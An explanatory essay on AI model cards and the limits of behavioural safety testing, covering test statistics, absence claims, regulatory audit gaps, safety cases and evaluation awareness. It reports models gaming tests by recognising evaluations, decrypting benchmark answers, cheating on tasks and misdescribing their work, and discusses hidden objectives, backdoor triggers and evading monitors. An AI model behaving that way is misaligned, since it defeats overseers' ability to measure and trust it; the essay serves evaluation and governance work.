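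Critics often object that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, cost a lot and are of little use to the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically skilled developers, who are better able to use them than ordinary consumers. This is reasonable, but their own template has nine sections, and many people who upload models to Hugging Face don't even describe the models' limitations. The EU's AI Act may also discourage developers from changing their licences, because a licence that restricts use may not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. It is not yet known whether the three layers would reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing misuse rates between well and poorly governed models.

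### Whether the developer feels the result

There is little sign that users reward careful documentation. Chae and colleagues compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation, and found that differences in downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered more. Meta and Google tended to use many of the keywords, and Qwen tended to use few. Widely used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI varied, some with detailed documentation and others with little.

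Counting keywords is a crude way to measure documentation, and a sample of 500 popular models can't show what happens among obscure ones. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which downloads rose after a researcher wrote cards for 42 poorly documented models. Perhaps people want a basic description that lets them use a model but care much less about additional safety information. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) argues that cards became normal because hundreds of models were competing for developers, who passed over the ones without reliable information. Competition could explain why nearly every popular model has a card, but it evidently hasn't made the cards thorough about safety.

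Lawsuits affect developers more than lost downloads do, but fear of lawsuits is also one reason companies withhold details of their data. Harsher consequences for what a developer discloses can therefore make disclosures vaguer, unless the law also specifies what the developer must disclose and someone enforces it.

### A card that its readers could use

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card that avoids most of these problems, for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. Platforms can recognise known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, but they need classifiers to find new images. Fewer than five such classifiers were commercially available in April 2026, according to François and colleagues, and safety teams often gave up on tools because they couldn't evaluate them. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone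 for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free software for safety teams, calls OpenAI's card the first for any classifier of this kind.

The card's main readers are specialists who have a decision to make. OpenAI offers the classifier free to approved organisations. Applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC is the American body that receives such reports, and it helped OpenAI build and test the classifier.

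*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. OpenAI also disclosed weaker results for the youngest children and said it had not tested the classifier on video.

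A safety team would struggle to discover the racial gap for itself. Its reviewers look at the images the classifier flags, so they notice false alarms but not the images it misses. The team can't easily assemble a test set either, because possessing these images is a crime in most countries. Once the team knows about the gap, it can lower the score at which the classifier flags an image, which catches more abuse but produces more false alarms. It can also add a second detection tool or send more images to human reviewers.

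OpenAI also explains why precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, can differ greatly between a test set and a live platform. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it flags 900 abusive images and 10 harmless ones, so its precision is about 99%. On a platform that receives a million images, of which 100 are abusive, it flags 90 abusive images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is below 1%. A team that planned its staffing from the test result would have far too few reviewers.

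OpenAI therefore tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images for reviewers to check than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

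The card's admirers have reasons to favour it. Camille François and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote both the April and November articles. François is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch, and Mitchell led the original proposal for model cards. OpenAI also produced the main error rates itself. To let others check such figures, François and colleagues had suggested that a trusted organisation keep a secure set of verified images and run developers' classifiers on it. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

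The card's greatest weakness is that it puts little pressure on OpenAI to act on the results. Makers of rival classifiers don't publish comparable figures, so a customer troubled by the 61.3% might switch to a tool with a larger, undisclosed gap. A developer that publishes first also risks criticism that its silent competitors avoid. Rodriguez and colleagues say that OpenAI should be expected to investigate the disparity and show improvement, but they don't identify any rule that would compel it to. They do point to other areas of image recognition where greater transparency has led to less racial bias.

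### When cards work

The classifier card is useful because it gives error rates for one task to people who do that task and can change how they do it. OpenAI also runs the classifier on its own servers, so customers use the model the card describes, not a version someone else has altered. If other makers published results on the same test, customers could compare tools, and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to close the gap.

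Cards for foundation models usually have to serve many kinds of reader. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) applies a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. Benchmark scores may pass this test for researchers and customers but mean little to investors or policymakers, who may need to know where the risks lie and who in the company is responsible for them. Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope, so both have an interest in better reporting. Still, their test helps explain why a 300-page system card can leave a particular reader with nothing to act on.

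Better organisation would solve only part of this problem, because a foundation model has many uses, each with its own kinds of error. A hospital using the model to summarise patient notes needs to know how often it omits an allergy, while a bank using it to answer customers needs to know how often it misstates a fee. The model's developer can't measure every such error in advance. The company that builds the hospital's product can measure how often allergies are omitted, and is often better placed to write a card that the hospital can use.

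## What a behavioural test can and cannot establish

Whether a behavioural test provides enough evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. If the company behind a hospital's summarising tool tests it on old patient notes and finds ten omitted allergies in 1,000 summaries, it has a useful estimate of how often the tool omits allergies when summarising notes of that kind. The same method couldn't show that the underlying model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues without revealing it.

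### Three kinds of claim

Testers need only one sound example to show that a model has a capability. If a model writes a program that breaks into a particular server, it has that ability, even if it failed many times before. Kaur (2026) adds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that such a finding is stronger the less likely the testers' procedure is to produce it by mistake.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how people evaluate language models and found several ways in which a good score can mislead, including overlap between tests and training data, and reward hacking. Researchers also often fail to check whether differences in scores are due to chance. In one review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These problems affect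 rankings and scores most. To find out whether a model can do one particular thing, testers can set it a new task and check the result by hand.

A bounded claim is about a specified behaviour under specified conditions. An example is "the product omits an allergy in fewer than 1% of summaries of this hospital's notes". Testers can support such a claim by sampling, much as a pollster estimates how people will vote.

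An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks some property in all conditions, for example that it has no hidden objective or will never deceive its developer. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model's outputs are sufficient evidence for a capability or a limit on bias, but not for an absence claim, because a model that conceals a property throughout the tests leaves the same record as one that never had it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a finite set of tests can't single out a model's underlying values if the model adapts its behaviour to the test. It compares this to ordinary software testing, which doesn't establish what a program does on paths the testers never ran.

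Everyday wording can make an absence claim look like a test result. An example is "This model can't help anyone build a biological weapon", which no test can show. The testers may have found that "experts got no useful help from the model in 500 attempts", which is a bounded claim.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Suppose a product fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and testers run *n* independent tests that fairly sample real use. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure, and call this the rule of three.

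With 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people use the product 10 million times a day, the tests can't rule out as many as 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failure is, since a missing allergy matters much more than a clumsy sentence.

Kaur works out how often a model with a known failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

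| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first two columns match real test sets. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. AdvBench is therefore large enough to catch a model that fails once in 100 requests, but a model that fails once in 10,000 will nearly always pass.

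The number of tests a regulator needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who must decide whether a model's failure rate is a given figure or half that, and who initially thinks the two equally likely. If the regulator considers releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as delaying the better one, it needs enough tests without a failure to make the higher rate at most one-hundredth as likely as the lower one. That takes about 900 tests when the higher rate is 1 in 100, about 9,200 when it is 1 in 1,000 and about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

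These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. Test writers commonly produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to handle them alike. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. If 10,000 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 2,900 independent tests. The upper bound rises to roughly 0.1%, or about 10,000 failures a day in the example above. Kaur treats this correction as approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

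A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports running each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. A single run agreed with the majority result for only 92.5% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs even at the setting meant to make a model's answers least random. Testing many prompts once each still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it will miss most of the prompts that fail one time in 50, which an attacker may be able to resend until they fail.

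Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to do these calculations. Kaur looked at nine public safety documents from frontier developers and found only one result for which a reader could learn the exact numbers of failures and tests. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. From this a reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would do so. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, and the card didn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

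### When tests do not resemble real use

The rule of three applies only to uses like the ones in the test. Suppose a model always fails on a certain kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts but 1 in 100 real ones. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no such request, and the developer will then report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. The true rate in use is 1%, or 100,000 failures a day if the model is used 10 million times a day.

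Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A customer who lives in a snowy region meets those conditions on nearly every trip. Srivastava also proves that clever analysis can't make up for the missing data. Let *ε* be the share of risky inputs in the test, *δ* their share in real use, *L* the extra harm they cause on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* the number of tests. Consider a safe model and an unsafe one that differ only on the risky inputs. Whatever method an analyst uses to estimate the harm rate from the tests, the average error for at least one of the two models will be at least

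(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)^*m*.

With the figures in the example above and *L* = 1, this comes to about 0.23 percentage points, or nearly 23,000 uses a day.

Medicine has a similar problem, because people who volunteer for a drug trial may differ from the patients who later take the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains that randomly assigning volunteers to the drug or a placebo allows a fair comparison between the two groups, but doesn't make either group typical of the population.

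The mismatch is more serious for some AI products than for others. The hospital's supplier can test on last month's notes, and OpenAI tested its child-safety classifier on images that users had uploaded. The developer of a new foundation model has no record of how people will use it, and relies partly on collections of hostile prompts. Kaur compared two of these collections with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the hostile prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This difference is partly deliberate, because the collections are meant to resemble attacks, which are rare in ordinary use. They might resemble real attacks closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

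### Why clean tests may not reveal a hidden property

Better sampling solves much of the problem for bounded claims. Absence claims face a further difficulty, which Bayes' rule makes precise. The rule multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a model with some bad property shows it in each test with probability *q*, and a model without the property never appears to have it. A clean test then has probability 1 − *q* if the property is present and 1 if it is absent. Observing *n* independent clean tests therefore multiplies the odds that the property is present by (1 − *q*)^*n*.

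If a model has a 10% probability of having the property before testing, the odds are 1 to 9. If *q* is 0.01, 300 clean tests multiply those odds by about 0.049, which lowers the probability to about 0.5%. The table shows results for properties that are harder to bring out.

| Chance that a test reveals the property (*q*) | Probability of the property after 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 0.5% |
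|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 310 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6% | about 3,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.7% | about 31,000 |
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough |

When *q* is zero, even a million tests would give a developer no more reason than before to think that the property is absent.

In practice nobody knows *q*, and this limits what testing can achieve even for an optimist. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance that the model has a bad property that each test has a 1% chance of revealing, and a 5% chance that it has one that tests never reveal. After 300 clean tests, the probability of a bad property has fallen to about 5.5%. More clean tests of the same kind can't bring it below about 5.3%, because they are evidence only against the kind that tests can reveal.

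*q* might be close to zero for several reasons. The property might appear only over weeks of work, while the tests last an hour. The model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Or the behaviour might depend on a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase. Testers can search for triggers by choosing each question in the light of earlier answers, but Srivastava proves that this doesn't always help. One can design a model whose triggers are scattered so evenly that every question, however the tester chooses it, has the same small chance of hitting one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, one can even design a trigger that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and that no tester with realistic computing power could find from the outside. These worst-case proofs show that such models are possible, but give no reason to think that a typical commercial model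 is one of them.

Testers can also raise *q* considerably. Kaur compares a fixed list of prompts with a skilled campaign of attacks that exposes 90% of unsafe models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe passes one such campaign, that chance falls to about 1.2%. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if each prompt exposed an unsafe model one time in 1,000 and raised a false alarm for a safe model one time in 2,000.

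A campaign's false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. If the campaign also flagged 85% of safe models, a clean result would lower the chance that a model is unsafe only to about 6.9%. A red team's record of breaking nearly every model it attacks therefore does not show that its failure to break one means much. Counting every question in a campaign as a separate test does not help, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last, has run only one trial.

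Testers can estimate *q* by training a model to have the bad property and measuring how often their methods expose it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate, without which nobody can judge how strongly a clean result suggests that the property is absent. Even a published rate would be reliable for the real model only if the property were as easy to expose there as in the model the testers built.

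### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments have come to rely on behavioural tests for claims that such tests can't support. They call the result an audit gap, the difference between the access needed to verify a rule's safety claims and the access independent verifiers have. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, since "fragile assurance" means only that people are placing more confidence in the claim than the evidence justifies.

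To show how common the gap is, they compiled an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines, treaties and company policies. They selected seven as anchor cases:

| Instrument | Access that its evidence assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Black-box tests and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Black-box tests and documents | Red |
| Singapore's framework for generative AI and its AI Verify toolkit | Black-box tests | Green/amber |
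| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Black-box tests and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Black-box tests and documents | Amber |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Black-box tests | Amber |
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | Black-box tests | Amber |

For each instrument, Seth and Sankarapu recorded what it requires, what would have to be true of a model for that requirement to be meaningful, what evidence the instrument accepts, and what access that evidence depends on. They compared this with the access that four evaluators (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, and rated the entries by colour. Green means verifiers already have enough access. Amber means a special arrangement, such as supervised work on a model in a secure environment, could provide it, and red means verifiers don't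 have the necessary access at any scale. Of the 21 entries, 16 are amber and three are red. Singapore's entry is the only one with any green, and a United Nations resolution has no rating.

The inventory is weaker evidence than its size suggests, and the clearest problem is its red rating for SB 53. It lists the same access for SB 53 as for Article 55, South Korea and India, which are all rated amber. Seth and Sankarapu justify the red rating by saying that the law requires claims about the absence of hidden objectives and about limits on loss of control. But the descriptions and summaries that the law requires needn't make such claims. Even on the risk that a model circumvents oversight, the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires only an account of how the developer assesses and manages it. A developer could comply by reporting that its tests can't rule out a hidden objective,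 and the law's ban on misleading statements is a reason not to claim more. The stated aim of adversarial testing under Article 55 is "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, and a provider can pursue that aim without proving that no risks remain.

The paper also wrongly states that California dropped civil penalties when SB 53 replaced an earlier bill. SB 53 contains penalties, though amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The error is worrying because SB 53 is one of only four entries that Seth and Sankarapu checked against the primary text. For the other 17, they relied on secondary sources and official summaries.

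The paper acknowledges that its ratings are partly normative, since someone has to judge what access a verifier should ordinarily expect. Another difficulty is that its scale ranks documents between black-box and grey-box access, although access to documents doesn't depend on access to the model. Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, which may benefit if regulators start to demand evidence from inside models, as the paper recommends.

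Seth and Sankarapu tested how much the result depends on their judgement by changing the ratings of the five most debatable amber entries. They still found no instrument for which verifiers had enough access to check every claim. But they kept the assumption that these instruments call for absence claims, and most of the result depends on that assumption. They concede elsewhere that many of the instruments may deliberately ask developers to follow and document a process, because regulators know that complete verification is impossible.

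The argument about hidden properties follows from the arithmetic and doesn't need the inventory. The inventory was meant to show that governments already demand proof of absence, but the laws of California and the EU don't support this. The danger of fragile assurance lies more in the decisions people make with test results than in what these laws require. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments before deciding to release a model, and whoever makes that decision may take a failure to find signs of a hidden objective as proof that the model doesn't have one.

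### How much bounded claims cover

One reply to Seth and Sankarapu, which they largely accept, is that regulators can often manage without claims that a system lacks some property. Singapore's toolkit tests whether a system copes with specified changes to its inputs and whether its results differ between groups of people, and outsiders can repeat these tests without seeing inside the model. Many everyday concerns can be tested this way, including biased hiring tools, inaccurate summaries and chatbots that give bad advice on known topics. For these, a regulator can set a maximum failure rate, require a large enough sample of real use and check the result.

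Behavioural testing works less well for catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If one use in a billion led to such an incident, a model with 10 million uses a day would cause one about every 100 days. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was no higher than that would take about three billion tests with no such incident. Kaur treats 100,000 tests as the practical limit. She recommends that developers say when a harm is too rare for that many tests to detect, and state what other evidence they are relying on.

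Regulators can partly avoid this problem by asking about capabilities instead of rates. Testers can check whether a model is able to give expert-level help with a biological attack without waiting for a real attempt, and a single success is enough to justify stronger safeguards. If the model fails, the conclusion that it lacks the capability is still an absence claim, but testers can raise *q* by giving the model better tools, more attempts or further training. A failure is then informative as long as the model isn't deliberately underperforming. A hidden objective is harder to test for because there may be no task that would reveal it.

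### Safety cases

Another reply is that nobody has to rely on tests alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety methods for advanced AI, quotes the standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It also explains that engineers develop the case from the start of a project and maintain it until they retire the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven categories of evidence for a safety case, including tests, expert judgement, formal proofs, operating experience and study of a model's internal mechanisms.

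A safety case is most useful when it replaces a claim that something is absent, such as harmful goals, with a claim that is easier to support. Google DeepMind attempted this in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that even a model with harmful goals would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm inside the company. It then presented tests in which the model performed poorly on tasks that required these abilities.

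Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's argument that its model is unable to scheme. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise the argument's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but find that the tests support a much weaker conclusion than the one DeepMind draws. They judge that the results moderately support the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the relevant behaviour on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks abilities that would matter in real use.

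Part of the weakness comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the 11 amounted to about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly, which would reveal little about its awareness. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests especially informative, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to evade a monitoring system.

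The reviewers also challenge the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The damage required no concealment, because the update went through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed. This is a fair objection to DeepMind's headline claim, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. It is weaker against a narrower claim about deliberate, covert sabotage, which seems to be what DeepMind meant.

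The review has its own limits. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document in deciding to release the model or had published it only as research, but they judged it by the standard for a release decision. They had little contact with the company and set out to find reasons the system might be unsafe. Still, their findings suggest that a safety case with little evidence besides its tests has the same weaknesses as those tests.

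Bayes' rule implies that, in the example with a floor of about 5.3%, more evidence helps only if it would probably look different for a model that conceals the property in every test. Another set of similar tests wouldn't help, but records of how the developer trained the model might, as might evidence from the model's internals. A developer can also argue that its safeguards would limit the damage even if the model did have a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this argument can bound the risk if the safeguards work as planned, but point out that it doesn't establish whether the model has the objective. A regulator who mainly wants to prevent harm may not need to know whether it does.

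### The comparison with aviation and medicine

Defenders of behavioural testing often point out that people trust aircraft and medicines largely because someone has tested them. Kaur finds support for testing in the history of drug regulation. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but required larger and better-planned ones, and they limited a company's claims to what its trial could detect.

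But neither industry relies on testing the finished product alone. Barrett and colleagues note that developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no known method of black-box testing can demonstrate. Engineers in these fields also analyse the design, control how the product is built and examine the organisation that builds it. Seth and Sankarapu add that specialists understand fairly well how physics and chemistry limit the ways an aircraft or a drug can fail. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

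A drug that damages the liver does so in a trial as well as in ordinary use, although researchers may need many patients to notice. Unlike a model, it can't behave differently because someone is measuring its effects. A larger and more representative trial therefore always helps with a drug, but a larger and more representative test of a model helps only if the property can appear during the test.

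Drug companies and regulators also keep collecting evidence after approval, through follow-up studies and reports of individual cases, because rare side effects may appear only once many people take the drug. SB 53 has a modest counterpart, which requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such reports can reveal failures too rare for any practical test to find, provided the early failures are small enough for people to learn from them before a catastrophic one.

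## When a model recognises that it is being tested

Every behavioural test rests on the assumption that a model acts much as it would in use. That assumption is in doubt when a model recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, argues that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, compromises the conclusions people draw from tests unless they take countermeasures.

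A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines an audit only when it changes the model's behaviour in a way the auditor can't work out. The model may still act exactly as it otherwise would. If it does act differently, it may look safer or less safe than it is, but an auditor who knows the direction and size of the difference can correct for it. For example, if a model is known to break rules half as often in tests as in ordinary use, the auditor can double the measured rate.

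### How often models recognise tests

The simplest way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models classify 500 conversations as tests or real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 71%, compared with 82% for people in earlier research.

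Much of the models' ability to recognise tests came from recognising their format. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which some tests read like casual chat and some ordinary requests were laid out like benchmark questions. On these prompts, the best score fell to 62%, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 64% to 49%. All of these models are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

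More capable models sometimes bring up tests unprompted in their reasoning, the working text that a model writes before its answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya measured how often this happened over the training of the company's o3 model. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues what its developers intend. During training meant only to improve o3's capabilities, the share of these tests in which its reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model wasn't just mentioning alignment tests everywhere.

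Awareness of being tested can also distort capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web and decrypted the answers.

How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) summarises the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of testing in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This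 drop is hard to interpret because the newer model may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned fewer.

Anthropic has tried to get round this by examining its models' internal activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for interpreting activations reviewed each transcript from the company's automated audits, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

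Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may suspect a test but should behave the same either way. The 43% figure suggests that Mythos 5.2 often behaves differently when it suspects a test. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Awareness might have led the model to refuse something it would otherwise have done, or to take a risk because nothing seemed real. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust Anthropic's other safety results up or down to account for awareness. cheema adds that confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell even how common awareness was.

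### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Apollo Research faced the same uncertainty when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it said it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work, according to Longterm Wiki. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a similar concern that METR had about Anthropic's own risk report on the model. Neither judgement implies that Opus 4.6 behaves worse outside tests. To find out whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes.

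In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), summarised experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed an internal signal that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to distinguish tests from conversations. Stated awareness fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing the signal may have disturbed other things in the model, so reduced awareness may not explain the whole rise.

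A less invasive method is to tell the model about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When peralice added one line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

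This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice chose the line that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. The post calls its findings "very tentative", and peralice has dropped an earlier title that called the model paranoid. On a whole benchmark of such baited tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and it seemed to misdescribe its work about as often as Opus 5.5 did. This makes the result more worrying, because a customer who saw only the benchmark might think Fable 5.2 much more honest than it is.

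By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 3 November 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations from production, meaning real use. In both, an agent in the middle of a long task came across something like a warning or a restriction and had to decide how to respond.

Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article by a consultant, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% of the time when told that it was about resisting prompt injection. A model looking for hidden instructions may well mistake a genuine warning for one.

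The OpenAI and Fable results may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentioned a test and hinted at its purpose by saying that the benchmark measured behaviour. The hint may have mattered more than the mention of a test. Running Fable 5.2 with a line that mentions a test but not its purpose would help to settle this. So would running it with an unrelated line of similar length, because cheating rates can be sensitive to wording. METR (2026) made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup.

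### Whether tests make models look safer

Hsu and Arnesen's result is reassuring in one respect, since a regulator who relied on these tests would have been too cautious. But OpenAI was studying its own deployments and had to judge which real situations were comparable to the tests. The explanation for the gap is also incomplete. The gap was largest in models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test, but this is only a correlation. The experiment shows that a stated purpose can change test results, but not that mistaken guesses caused the whole gap.

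Even tests that are too harsh on every model can mislead people who compare models. Suppose two models are equally safe in use, but one is better at guessing what a test is for. That model will score higher, so a developer could raise its models' scores by making them better at guessing, but no safer.

Nayan and colleagues tested how 35 open models responded to harmful requests when the prompt described the situation in different ways. The table gives the average share of requests the models complied with.

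| What the prompt said about the situation | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| It was hypothetical | 18.1% |
| It was real | 12.2% |
| A grader would assess the response | 13.2% |

On average, the models were about equally cautious when told that the situation was real and when told about a grader. These averages don't support, as a general rule, the claim in the paper's summary that test scores overstate how safely a model behaves in use. Individual models varied much more. One small Qwen model's compliance rate was 30 percentage points higher when it was told that the situation was hypothetical, so a test that seemed unreal to it would make it look more dangerous than it is.

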